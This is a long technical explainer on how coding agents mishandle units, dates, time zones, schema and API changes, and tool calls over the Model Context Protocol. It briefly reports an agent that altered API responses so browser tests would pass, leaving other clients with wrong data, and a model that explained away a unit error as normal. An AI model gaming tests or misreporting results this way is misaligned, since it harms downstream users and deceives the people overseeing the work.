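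In another run, with Claude Opus 4.6, the simulation used 12 kilograms per mole for the molar mass of carbon. The correct value is 12 grams per mole, or 0.012 kilograms, so part of the calculation was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The mistake is easy to make because reference tables usually list molar mass in grams per mole, while the formula needed kilograms.

Asking the model whether a result makes sense may not expose a unit error. In a run with a GPT model, a wrong unit for the molar mass and a faulty density formula together caused the simulation to show almost no reaction. The model explained this as normal for a slow reaction. The researcher found the errors by checking the formulas.

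Chiang and He studied one researcher, who used 71 prompts to build one simulation and also classified the failures. Their results show that such errors can happen and persist, but not how often. They recommend calculating every numerical parameter independently before accepting a stage of the work. For a unit conversion, that means testing it against a value worked out by hand, such as 10 lbf·s becoming 44.5 N·s.

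### What to do with an unlabelled number

Suppose a coding agent has to calculate the total load of a delivery truck in kilograms, and each parcel's record has a field such as `weight: 12` with no unit. It can proceed as follows:

1. **Look for a stated unit.** It might be in the interface specification, a code comment or the form where staff enter the weight. The agent should read the whole label, because part of it can mislead. For example, "kWh" contains "kW" but measures energy, not power.
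2. **Trace the number in both directions.** The code that writes the weight may show that it comes from a scale set to pounds. A consumer that multiplies it by 0.4536 is treating it as pounds.
3. **Compare it with an independent value.** If the product catalogue lists the same item at 5.4 kg, the ratio is 12/5.4, or about 2.2, which suggests pounds. The agent should check several parcels, because packaging or a typing error could distort one of them.
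4. **Report any conflict before fixing it.** The specification might require kilograms while the producer writes pounds, as in the orbiter's case. But existing consumers may already convert the weights to make up for this. If the agent corrects the producer alone, those consumers will convert kilograms as though they were pounds.
5. **Convert once, where the number enters the new code.** The agent should leave the stored value alone and give the converted one a clear name, such as `weight_kg`.
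6. **Test the conversion against a known answer.** A parcel of 12 pounds should come out at about 5.44 kg.
7. **Ask if the unit is still unclear.** A parcel could easily weigh 12 pounds or 12 kilograms, so a reasonable-looking total settles nothing. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should leave the load calculation unfinished and explain in the pull request which unit it needs to know.

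## Writing and reading dates and times

An unlabelled weight leaves out one fact, its unit, but a date can leave out several. The text 03/04/2026 doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, and 09:00 doesn't show whose nine o'clock it is. A program that writes a timestamp, which is a record of a moment in time, has to settle up to five things:

- the order of the day, month and year
- the offset from UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference clock), such as −05:00 for New York in winter
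- the time zone, which is the set of rules that gives a place its offset on each date
- the precision, such as seconds or milliseconds
- the starting point, if the timestamp is a count

A consumer that assumes a different choice will often still get a valid date, so the failure is silent.

### One value, two dates

The date 25/12/2026 can only mean 25 December, because there is no 25th month. If the day and month are both 12 or less, a program can swap them and still get a valid date. A year has 12 × 12 = 144 such dates, but in 12 of them, such as 4 April, the two numbers are equal and the swap changes nothing. That leaves 132 dates, or 36% of the year, that a program can read as two different days.

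An agent can often work out whether the day or the month comes first by looking for a number above 12. If five dates are chosen at random from a year, the chance that none has a day above 12 is (144/365)⁵, or about 1%. But a file that covers only the first 12 days of a month gives no such evidence, however long it is. Lenient parsers, which try another order when the first fails, can also mix the two orders within one file. A parser that tries the month first reads 12/04/2026 as 4 December and 13/04/2026 as 13 April, so two consecutive days end up almost eight months apart.

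Times stored as counts can also be ambiguous. Many programs store a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, so 1767225600 is the start of 1 January 2026, which is 20,454 days of 86,400 seconds later. A program that expects milliseconds reads the same number as about 20.5 days, which gives a date of 21 January 1970. Checking that dates fall within a plausible range would catch an error that large.

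A wrong starting date can be harder to spot. Excel stores dates as a count of days and has two systems, one starting in 1900 and the other in 1904. The count 46023 is 1 January 2026 in the 1900 system and 2 January 2030 in the 1904 system, and both are plausible end dates for a contract.

### What the standards settle

The general standard for dates is ISO 8601, which the International Organization for Standardization publishes to reduce the risk of misinterpretation (ISO, 2019). It puts the year first, then the month and the day, and uses the Gregorian calendar and the 24-hour clock. It also allows other forms, such as a year with a week number, and times without a UTC offset. An interface specification that requires "ISO 8601" without further detail therefore leaves several choices open.

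Klyne and Newman (2002) considered the full ISO 8601 standard too complex for most Internet protocols, so *Date and Time on the Internet* (RFC 3339) selects one form from it. This form requires a four-digit year, a time down to the second and an offset, as in `2026-01-15T09:00:00-08:00`. The offset is local time minus UTC, so this example is 17:00 in UTC, which a program can also write as `2026-01-15T17:00:00Z`. Klyne and Newman excluded local times without an offset because readers in about 23/24 of the globe would misinterpret them, and the day of the week because it could contradict the date.

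Timestamps in this form sort correctly as text only if they all use the same offset and the same number of decimal places. The example above comes before `2026-01-15T10:00:00Z` in a text sort, even though it is seven hours later.

An offset describes only one moment, so it isn't enough for calculating other local times. Sharma and Bormann (2024), in *Date and Time on the Internet* (RFC 9557), added an optional suffix for the name of the time zone. In their example, it is midnight on 1 January 2020 in Paris, and the offset is +01:00. A program given the zone `Europe/Paris` can add six months and get midnight on 1 July, when the offset was +02:00, but a program given only +01:00 will be an hour off. They therefore forbid programs from copying the offset into the suffix just because another program requires a time zone. An agent might well take this shortcut when a tool call has a required zone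 field.

The offset and the zone name in a timestamp can disagree. An exclamation mark before the name, as in `[!Europe/Paris]`, requires the recipient to deal with the conflict, for example by rejecting the timestamp or asking the user. Without the mark, the recipient may ignore the name.

RFC 9557 also changed the meaning of "Z". In RFC 3339, "Z" implied that UTC was the preferred reference for the time, and `-00:00` meant that the local offset was unknown. But later versions of ISO 8601 didn't allow `-00:00`, so programmers used "Z" for both. RFC 9557 updated the rule to match this practice, so "Z" no longer implies that UTC is preferred.

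The rules behind the zone names are in the Time Zone Database, which IANA (the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) maintains.

| Source | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 8601 | Year-first order, calendar and clock | Which of its forms to use, and whether to include an offset |
| RFC 3339 | One form for an exact moment | The time zone, and any precision finer than a second |
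| RFC 9557 | Where to put the zone name, and how to handle a conflict | Future local times that a rule change could move |
| IANA database | The offset for each zone and date | Which zone the user meant |

### Two improvements that do harm

In the invoice case, the agent's change to year-first dates stopped the accounting import at once. A more lenient program could accept the new dates but misread them, which could do lasting damage. For example, when the general parser in dateutil, a popular Python library, is set to day-first dates, it reads 2026-04-03 as 4 March because it treats the number after the year as the day. It reads 2026-04-13 correctly, since there is no 13th month. An agent that rewrote the feed in ISO format could test it with a date after the 12th, see the right result and still corrupt 132 dates a year.

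The other improvement is to convert every time to UTC. This is good practice for past events, such as payments, but it can shift a future appointment. Suppose a dentist in Vancouver books a patient in February 2026 for 09:00 on 15 January 2027. Under the rules at the time, Vancouver would be at −08:00 that day, so an agent converting the booking system to UTC stores the appointment as 17:00 UTC. British Columbia then adopts −07:00 all year, a change recorded in IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026). Once the booking system has the new rules, it converts 17:00 UTC to 10:00, an hour later than the time the patient was given.

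The system should have stored 09:00, the date and the zone name `America/Vancouver`, and calculated the UTC time when needed. Klyne and Newman deliberately excluded times like this, which depend on future political decisions, from their RFC, and Sharma and Bormann also left them out of theirs. An RFC 9557 timestamp with both the old offset and the zone name would at least reveal the conflict, but it wouldn't show whether to keep the local hour or the original UTC time.

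A zone name helps only if each program has current rules. British Columbia's change took legal effect on 9 March 2026 but doesn't affect its clocks until 1 November. In April, a participant on IANA's mailing list said it was prudent to delay the update, partly to see what nearby border regions would do. Other software then has to adopt each release. PostgreSQL, a database program, has its own copy of the rules. *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026b* (Lane, 2026) updated that copy for several supported versions. A server without that update could still give Vancouver's offset as −08:00 in January.

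The next release added similar changes for Alberta and Morocco, and IANA (2026) warned that Alberta's change would probably cause problems in other software. The database can also lag behind actual clock changes. According to IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026a* (2026), Moldova had used the European Union's changeover times since 2022, four years before the database recorded the change.

### How a spreadsheet changed the names of genes

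Sometimes people change a convention because a tool keeps misreading it. *Mistaken Identifiers* (Zeeberg et al., 2004) reported that Excel's default settings changed the name of the tumour suppressor gene DEC1 to "1-DEC". At least 30 gene names were at risk of becoming dates. Nobody can reliably recover the names from the converted file, because "1-Mar" could have been either MARCH1 or MARC1.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta scanned the supplementary files of papers from 18 journals for *Gene Name Errors Are Widespread in the Scientific Literature* (2016). Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (about a fifth) contained converted names. In *Gene Name Errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues repeated the scan and found errors in 30.9% of 11,117 articles from 2014 to 2020. Part of the difference is due to better detection, as their program also recognised names that had become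 five-digit day counts, such as 46266 for 1 September 2026. But they found no sign that the 2016 paper's warning had reduced the problem.

In 2020, the committee that names human genes announced in *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature* that it had renamed all the genes whose symbols Excel turned into dates. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The old names were no worse for biologists talking to each other, but the committee could change the official list for everyone, which no single laboratory could do. Three years later, Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion. The old names remain in earlier papers and datasets, so an agent that combines gene lists from different years has to recognise both old and new names.

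### How well language models calculate with dates

The standards make a time unambiguous, but a model can still calculate it wrongly. When clocks go forward, one minute after 01:59 is 03:00, and when they go back, the same clock time occurs twice. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduced a benchmark called CivilTime-Bench to test such cases. It covers:

- skipped, repeated and ambiguous local times
- conversions between time zones, including offsets such as Kathmandu's +05:45
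- crossings of the international date line
- week numbers and the first day of the week
- business days, relative dates such as "next Monday" and time intervals

The benchmark has 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions that a program generated from templates. Another 500 questions, called HumanTime-500, resemble everyday requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a billing deadline. GPT-5 Pro wrote these 500, and three people checked them.

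Each answer must be in a fixed format, such as a timestamp with an offset, or be the word "ABSTAIN" if no valid time exists. The researchers measured format validity and correctness separately. The table gives results for HumanTime-500, first with minimal instructions and then with a prompt that spells out the format and the date conventions. The last column is the share of answers in a valid format minus the share of correct answers.

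| Model | Correct | Valid format but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% → 73.0% | 22.4% → 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% → 63.0% | 39.0% → 36.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0% → 45.0% | 26.0% → 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% → 20.8% | 39.2% → 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% → 30.2% | 44.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% → 13.2% | 19.2% → 51.0% |

The instructions helped the four smaller open models produce valid timestamps, but many of those timestamps were wrong. Phi-4's answers all became valid, yet the share that were valid and wrong more than doubled. This makes errors harder to catch, because a program that checks only the format would have rejected many of the earlier answers. (A seventh model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, scored zero with minimal instructions because it kept repeating the prompt.)

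Worked examples of the same type of question helped more, raising Qwen's accuracy to 51.8% when it was given eight. Among the answers received from GPT-5-nano, accuracy was 80% with two examples and 82% with eight. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.6% to 67.8% because the researchers counted missing answers as wrong.

After training on the generated questions, four open models scored 74.6 to 86.6% on test questions made from the same templates. But the three with valid results on both parts scored only 36.6 to 45.2% on HumanTime-500. Phi-4 scored 36.6% there, lower than it had with the detailed prompt and no training.

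The benchmark has some faults. Of its 1,134 generated test questions about ambiguous local times, 964 have a reference answer that lists the same moment twice. The scorer treats the two as a single time, so a model could score well on these questions without noticing an ambiguity. The generated data also uses two vertical bars for both ambiguous times and intervals, although the benchmark's written convention reserves the bars for ambiguous times and two dots for intervals. All seven models tested are small or no longer current, so the results don't show how often today's best agents make these mistakes.

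### Does the way a model splits a date matter?

A model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can cut a date into odd pieces. For example, Gemma 3's tokeniser splits "2034" into four digits and the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three fragments. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such splitting explains mistakes with dates. They translated 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and used four date formats in each of the five languages, which gave 15,000 questions.

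They scored each tokeniser from 0 to 1 on how badly it fragmented the dates. They also tested how well a linear formula could recover the year, month or day from a model's internal activity. Accurate recovery would suggest that the model represents time in an orderly way.

Fragmentation mattered most in Hausa and Arabic, the two languages with the least training data, where its correlations with accuracy in date arithmetic were −0.97 and −0.89. In English, the correlation was only −0.17. Accuracy in English and Chinese was more closely related to how orderly the representation of time was, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. An analysis of 285,000 answers from 19 models found the same pattern after controlling for differences between questions and between models.

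These are correlations, and two languages are too few to support a general claim about languages with little training data. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning or using tools. Still, the English results give an agent little reason to rewrite a project's dates in a format its own tokeniser handles better.

### What to leave to a date library

An agent should use a date library to parse dates, convert between zones, add days and calculate week numbers. It should give the parser the exact format instead of letting it guess. It also needs to know how the library handles clock changes. In Python's standard library, adding one minute to 01:59 in New York on 14 March 2027 gives 02:00, a time that won't exist that day. To get 03:00, the agent has to convert the time to UTC, add the minute and convert back.

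No library can answer the following questions, because they depend on what people mean:

- Is the value a moment or an appointment? A payment should keep its exact moment, while a dentist's appointment should usually keep its local hour.
- Whose time zone applies? It might be the user's, the office's or the server's. For a call between two countries, the organiser may have to choose whose clock time stays fixed if the rules change.
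- Does "a day later" mean 24 hours later or the same time tomorrow? The two differ by an hour when the clocks change.
- What should happen in a skipped or repeated hour? A backup due at 02:30 might run an hour late on the night the clocks go forward, but it probably shouldn't run twice when they go back.

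## Telling whether an API or schema change breaks its users

A date library can correctly convert a timestamp into a format that the next program can't read. Whether such a change does harm depends on which programs have been updated when they exchange data.

### Two directions of compatibility

Producers and consumers almost never update at the same moment, and one of them may roll back to an earlier version after a fault, so for a while new programs will read old data and old programs will read new data. A change is backward compatible if consumers using the new schema can read data written under the old one. It is forward compatible if consumers using the old schema can read data written under the new one. A change that is both is fully compatible.

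Suppose an online shop's order records contain an order number and a total, and the shop adds a required `currency` field. Old consumers ignore the extra field, so the change is forward compatible. But new consumers reading last year's orders find no currency, so the change isn't backward compatible. Giving the field a default of "USD" makes it compatible in both directions, provided all the old orders were in dollars.

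The direction of compatibility determines who should update first. Confluent, a company whose schema registry checks each new schema against earlier ones, advises updating consumers first if a change is only backward compatible. If it is only forward compatible, producers should update first, and consumers should update only after the old data is no longer available to them. With full compatibility, the order doesn't matter. The registry checks for backward compatibility by default, mainly so that a consumer can return to the start of a stored stream and read it again.

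By default, the registry compares a new schema only with the latest one, so it can miss incompatibilities with older versions. Suppose version 1 of the order schema has no currency field, version 2 adds one with a default, and version 3 keeps the field but removes the default. Both changes pass the check, but a consumer using version 3 can't read a version 1 order. A stricter setting compares the new schema with every earlier version.

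Sources define these terms differently. An online tutorial, *What is Schema Compatibility?*, swaps the definitions of backward and forward compatibility. For APIs, "backwards compatible" usually means old clients (the programs that call the API) still work with a newer server. This requires both kinds of compatibility as defined above, because the new server must read old requests and the old clients must read new responses.

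### Which changes break consumers

Several companies publish lists of the changes they regard as breaking. Google's *Backwards compatibility* gives rules and reasons, and GitHub's *Breaking changes* covers its code-hosting API. The payment companies Stripe and Montonio (in *API changes*) list changes they consider compatible. The table below draws on these lists and assumes that the producer doesn't control its consumers.

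| Change | Usual verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a field | Breaking | Consumers that read the field no longer find it |
| Rename a field | Breaking | It amounts to removing one field and adding another |
| Change a field's type | Breaking | Old code may reject the value or cut off part of it |
| Add an optional field to a response | Usually safe | Most consumers ignore fields they don't know |
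| Add an optional input | Safe if omitting it gives the old result | Old clients will never send it |
| Add a required input | Breaking | Old requests don't contain it |
| Add a value to a fixed list | Safe in requests, risky in responses | Old consumers may mishandle the new value |
| Change an error code | Breaking | Clients may use the code to decide whether to try again |
| Change the order of fields | Usually safe in JSON, breaking in files read by position | JSON consumers find fields by name |
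| Change a default | Breaking | The same request now has a different result |

Adding even an optional field to a response can break existing consumers. A JSON schema can forbid any field it doesn't list, and consumers that still enforce such a schema will reject records containing the new field.

An optional input needs a default that preserves the old behaviour. Suppose an API returns all of a customer's orders, and its developers add a `page_size` setting with a default of 100. An old client requesting a customer's 250 orders now receives only 100 and treats them as the complete list. Google warns about this case because the client has no reason to request more.

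The companies disagree about adding values to a fixed list. GitHub and Montonio count this as compatible, while Google allows it but advises caution if the new value will appear in responses. For example, a warehouse program might pack every order that isn't marked as shipped or cancelled. If the shop adds the status "on hold", the program will pack those orders too.

API providers also treat error codes and identifiers differently. GitHub counts a changed HTTP status code as breaking in a list for its client libraries, while Montonio counts a new error code as compatible. In a 2022 version of its list, Stripe reserved the right to change the length and format of object IDs. Google treats longer strings as incompatible because a customer may store them in a fixed-width database column.

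What counts as breaking is therefore partly a convention between a producer and its consumers. A developer who has read Stripe's list knows to leave room for longer IDs. An agent should look for the producer's own list before it applies a general one. If one team maintains the producer and all its consumers, it may be able to update them together. Under Google's rules, such teams should consider their own requirements.

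### Why nobody should reuse a field number

In Google's Protocol Buffers format, an arbitrary choice can become permanent. A schema gives each field a name, a type and a number, such as `int32 discount_cents = 4` for a discount in whole cents. Buf's *Tip of the week #1* (2025) explains that the binary form of a message identifies each field by its number and doesn't contain the name.

A discount of $7.99 takes up three bytes, which are 20 9F 06 in hexadecimal. The first byte combines the field number, 4, with a code for how the format stores the value. The other two encode 799. The developers could just as well have chosen 7 instead of 4. (The choice isn't entirely arbitrary, since numbers up to 15 take one byte and the next ones take two.)

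Suppose the shop stops offering discounts and deletes the field. A year later, a developer adds `int32 shipping_cents = 4`. A $7.99 shipping charge now produces the same three bytes that a $7.99 discount did. An accounting program that still has the old schema takes $7.99 off the bill, and a new program reading last year's orders treats their discounts as shipping charges. Both fields hold whole numbers, so neither program reports an error.

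The format cannot detect a reused field number. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* lists corrupted data and leaked personal information among the possible results, and describes a parsing error as the best case. *Proto Best Practices* forbids reusing a number even if no current program reads the field, because old messages may remain in a log and old code may still be running on another server.

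A developer who deletes the discount field should add the line `reserved 4;` to the schema so that the compiler reports an error if anyone reuses the number. The field's name should be reserved too, because the JSON form of a message identifies fields by name instead of number. Renaming a field can therefore break programs that exchange the data as JSON, even though the binary form stays the same.

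According to the guide, a common cause of reused numbers is renumbering fields to make their order neater. An agent tidying a schema with fields numbered 1, 2 and 4 might change the 4 to a 3, which in effect deletes the field and adds a new one. Speedscale, which sells testing software, reports in *AI Coding Agents Break What Works* that an agent gave an existing number to a field of a different type, causing errors on every call from a dashboard to one of the company's servers.

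### One corrected spelling, three failures

Each record in the shop's JSON order feed has a `status` field, which can be "cancelled". While fixing an unrelated bug in the program that writes the feed, a coding agent notices that the surrounding code uses American spelling, so it changes the value to "canceled". The schema requires only that the status be text, so the new records pass validation. A schema registry wouldn't flag the change either, because the schema hasn't changed.

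Three programs read the feed, and each fails in its own way:

- **The refund rule stops firing.** It sends a refund when the status equals "cancelled". No new record matches, so customers don't get their money back, and the program reports no error.
- **The monthly report undercounts.** Suppose customers cancel 200 of June's 4,000 orders, half of them after the agent's change. The report counts 100, which makes the cancellation rate 2.5% instead of 5%. A manager could easily take this for good news.
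- **The warehouse program rejects the record.** Its parser accepts only "placed", "shipped", "delivered" and "cancelled", so it stops with an error at the first "canceled" order.

Only the warehouse program's error would alert anyone on the first day.

Changing the spelling amounts to removing one value from a fixed list and adding another. GitHub counts the removal as a breaking change. If the schema had listed the four permitted values, validation would have caught the change, unless the agent had also changed the spelling in the schema.

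Undoing the edit leaves both spellings in the stored feed, so someone has to correct the affected records or make every consumer accept both. Someone also has to send the missing refunds. If the shop wants American spelling on its website, the agent can change the text that customers see and leave the stored value alone. Changing the stored value safely would mean updating every consumer to accept both spellings before the producer switches.

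An agent may also change an API's responses to satisfy a test. Speedscale describes a case its staff had "seen or heard about" in which an agent did this to make browser tests pass, and other clients got incorrect data as a result.

### Undocumented behaviour and version numbers

The refund rule relied on the exact spelling of a value that the schema described only as text, a kind of dependence that Hyrum's law predicts. The law came out of work on Google's core C++ libraries, where even simple changes caused failures in distant systems. Consumers can also depend on an API's response time or the wording of its error messages. An app might label the first order it receives "your latest order" because the API has always returned the newest one first, even though the documentation doesn't specify a sort order.

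A simple model shows why the number of users matters. Suppose each consumer has a probability q of relying on some undocumented behaviour, independently of the others. With n consumers, the probability that at least one relies on it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, this comes to about 1% for 10 consumers, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Changing an undocumented detail is therefore much less risky for an agent in a small internal API than in a popular one.

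If developers treated Hyrum's law as a ban on visible changes, they could do almost no maintenance. Google tells its developers not to change behaviour in ways likely to break "reasonable user code", and acknowledges that this requires judgement. Changing how a list of orders is sorted might break many reasonable apps, while a small change in response time probably wouldn't.

Producers can use version numbers to show whether they consider a change compatible. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version has three parts: major, minor and patch. Starting from version 2.4.1, a compatible bug fix leads to 2.4.2, a compatible new feature to 2.5.0 and an incompatible change to 3.0.0. A consumer can accept 2.5.0 automatically but review 3.0.0 before adopting it.

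A version number is only as reliable as the person or agent who chose it. An agent that regarded the new spelling of "cancelled" as a bug fix would release it as 2.4.2, and consumers that install patches automatically would get it without review. By Hyrum's law, even a genuine bug fix can break a consumer that relies on the bug. The shop's feed also has no version number at all.

Some web APIs let each client choose when to upgrade to a new version. GitHub names its API versions by date, and clients specify a version in each request. GitHub's *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (2026) announced the first version to include breaking changes since this dating scheme began. GitHub promises to support the previous version for at least 24 months after releasing a new one, so a client using the November 2022 version has until at least March 2028 to update. GitHub makes compatible additions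 to every supported version. An agent editing such a client should check which version the client requests before following the latest documentation.

### Should consumers tolerate mistakes?

The warehouse program would have kept working if it had accepted both spellings. In 1980, Jon Postel's specification for the Internet Protocol advised programmers to be conservative in what their software sends and liberal in what it accepts. Many engineers credit this advice, known as Postel's principle or the robustness principle, with helping the Internet succeed. Thomson and Schinazi argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023) that people have applied it too broadly.

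Postel justified his advice by pointing out that people might interpret even a careful specification differently. If programs are tolerant, people can start using a protocol before its specification is perfect and use what they learn to improve it. Tolerance also helps when the faulty software belongs to someone else or can't be updated. If the shop's order program belonged to another company, a warehouse that accepted both spellings could keep working while it waited for a fix.

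Strictness can also do more damage than the original error. Internet networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which routes they offer, and often pass on information from other networks without checking it. The specification required a router to reset the whole connection when it received an invalid update, even if the sender had only passed on the mistake. Many operators instead had their routers treat only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard set out precise rules based on that practice.

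Thomson and Schinazi object that tolerating errors lets them become permanent. If enough programs accept a mistake, its author has little reason to fix it, and each new program has to accept it too. This happened with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Its specification lets a client list optional features, called extensions, in any order in its opening message, but some widely used servers closed the connection if the last extension was empty. Makers of client software worked around the error by putting a non-empty extension last instead of forcing the servers to change.

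Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable situations. In one, most programs reject errors, so a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. In the other, most programs accept errors, so every new program has to accept them too. As with the two date formats in the invoice game, one program can't easily leave either situation on its own. For example, a single strict program in a tolerant system mostly cuts itself off. Thomson and Schinazi therefore want strict checks to be widespread, with clear error messages that reach the people who can correct the fault.

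This advice applies only where people can update the software. The Internet Architecture Board published it with broad but not unanimous approval, as some engineers doubted it applied so widely.

A specification can settle part of the dispute by stating what to do with unfamiliar input. If the format requires consumers to ignore new fields, they will all do the same thing without guessing. By contrast, the date parser that read 2026-04-03 as 4 March guessed what the sender meant. An agent writing the refund program should ignore new fields if the format allows it, but report an unknown status instead of treating the order as active. If the program has to accept "canceled" for a while, the agent should convert it to "cancelled" in one place, record why, and tell the producer's maintainers.

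### How often agents make potentially breaking changes

Ferdous and colleagues found that agents had a lower overall rate of potential breaking changes than humans. They started with 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests from Python projects, kept five kinds of task, and excluded files such as tests and examples. This left 23,333 agent patches and 36,991 human ones, where a patch is the change to one file in one commit. Their program compared the code before and after each patch to detect 17 patterns of structural change.

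| Task | Agent patches flagged | Human patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Performance work doesn't fit the contrast Ferdous and colleagues draw between new code and maintenance. They count it as new code, but agents did worse at it than humans.

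The overall rates are hard to compare because humans and agents did different mixtures of work. The human total of 7.40% is close to the human rate for new features, and no other human rate is above 5.32%, so new features must account for more than 85% of the human patches. Comparing rates within each type of task avoids this problem, but work with the same label can still differ. For example, maintainers might give agents small, self-contained features and keep the redesigns for themselves.

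The human pull requests were also larger, averaging about 36 patches each after filtering, compared with about five for the agents. The program flagged at least one patch in 21.18% of the human pull requests and 11.3% of the agents'. Based on these figures, affected pull requests had an average of nearly 13 flagged patches if written by humans and about 1.5 if written by agents. A few very large pull requests could therefore have raised the human rate considerably. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), another comparison based on the same collection, found that agent and human pull requests differed most clearly in how they divided work into commits and how many files they changed.

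Two of the researchers checked 94 of the flagged patches. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the program usually identified the patterns correctly. But they didn't check a sample of the patches it had passed, so we don't know how many structural changes it missed. The program also couldn't detect whether anyone used the code, so it would flag a renamed function that no other program calls. And it would miss both the new spelling of "cancelled" and the billing agent's new date format.

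## Calling tools and APIs that others maintain

An agent that edits the shop's order feed has to protect the programs that read it, but when an agent calls a tool, it is the consumer. Someone else chose the tool's field names, decided what they mean and will decide when they change.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the shop's payments team maintains a refund tool, and a support agent uses it to compensate a customer whose parcel arrived late. The call goes through five steps:

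1. The scaffold, which is the program around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act, adds the tool's name, description and input schema to the text the model reads. The schema is usually written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing JSON data.
2. The model picks the tool and writes its arguments as JSON.
3. The scaffold, the tool or both check the arguments against the schema.
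4. The payments program carries out the refund.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the model's text, and the model decides what to do next.

The tool is called `refund_order`, and its description is "Refund an order". Its schema requires an order number, a whole number called `amount` and one of three reasons. The shop owes the customer $20, so the model writes:

`{"order_id": "A1043", "amount": 20, "reason": "late"}`

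The arguments fit the schema and the tool reports success. But the payments program counts in cents, so the customer gets 20 cents.

### What a schema guarantees

Many model providers can force a model's arguments to fit a schema. A model chooses each token it writes according to the probabilities of the possible next tokens. With schema-constrained generation, the program running the model rules out every token that would make the output invalid. After `"amount":` it allows digits but not a quotation mark, because the value must be a number. After `"reason": "la` it allows only the rest of "late". If the model finishes its output, the result is valid JSON with every required field, the right types and only permitted values, as far as the provider supports the schema's rules.

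These guarantees cover form only. Both 20 and 2000 are whole numbers, so the constraint can't catch a mix-up between dollars and cents. It can also hide missing information. If the customer never gave an order number, the model still has to fill the required field and may invent one. The payments team could prevent the unit error by renaming the field `amount_cents`, and the scaffold should let the model ask a question instead of making a call.

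### The Model Context Protocol

If each of 10 AI applications needs its own connection to each of 50 tools, developers must write 500 connections. With a shared protocol, they write one for each application and one for each tool, or 60 in total. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a shared protocol that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools.

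An MCP host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. It contains a client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools and can also offer data and reusable prompts. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, in which each response repeats the identifier of the request it answers. They communicate through a local program's input and output streams (stdio) or over the web (Streamable HTTP).

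*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session works. The client and server first exchange their protocol versions and the features they support. The client then sends `tools/list` to get the available tools, and the host adds them to the model's options. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the arguments. A server can also notify the client when its list of tools changes.

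Versions of the MCP specification are named by date. Under the 2025 versions, the client proposes a version it supports, and the server either accepts it or offers another. If the client doesn't support the alternative, it disconnects. This negotiation covers the message format but not the tools, so a server can change every tool it offers while still using the same protocol version.

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The protocol therefore no longer belongs to one AI company, and anyone can propose changes to it in public.

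MCP leaves many decisions to the host's developers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used language models to classify 1,723 open-source hosts. Only 37.2% made the user approve a call before the tool ran, so in most of them nobody would have had a chance to notice the 20-cent refund before it went out. In 20.0% of the hosts, there was neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools.

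Other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and then gave to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a card, a JSON file that lists the agent's address and skills, so that other agents can send it tasks. The card has a standard form, but its author still decides what a skill such as "check stock" includes.

### An old transport and some common faults

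The March 2025 version of MCP replaced an earlier way of connecting over the web, known as SSE after the server-sent events it relied on. Later that year, Guo and colleagues examined 8,401 MCP projects, of which 341 were clients, and found that 56.9% of the clients used SSE. They took this as a sign that SSE was becoming the standard. (Some of these clients may have used the new transport, which can also send server-sent events.)

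SSE is now much less prominent, at least among published servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) calls it deprecated and reports that only 308 of 14,353 scanned servers still declared it. This figure counts servers, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which counts clients. A model that learned MCP from 2025 code could easily choose SSE for a new server, so a coding agent should check the current specification first.

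A server can also use the right transport and still give wrong results. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 faults that developers reported on GitHub. Some stop a session, as when one server printed ordinary command output into the stream reserved for protocol messages. Others produce no visible error. One note-keeping server accepted addresses containing `part_of` but stored them in another form, so it returned an empty result even though matching notes existed. An agent would probably conclude that there were none. Other servers reported success after a tool had failed.

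The researchers chose the repositories with the most fault reports, so their counts don't show how common each fault is. The 55 server developers who answered their survey had met an average of 20 of the 27 types of fault, but under 5% of the developers invited responded. Agents should allow for such faults by confirming important results separately. For example, after a refund, an agent can look up the order and compare the amount refunded with the amount owed.

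### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan collected every entry in the public MCP registry in August 2026, which came to 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a user's review at installation could be out of date within a day.

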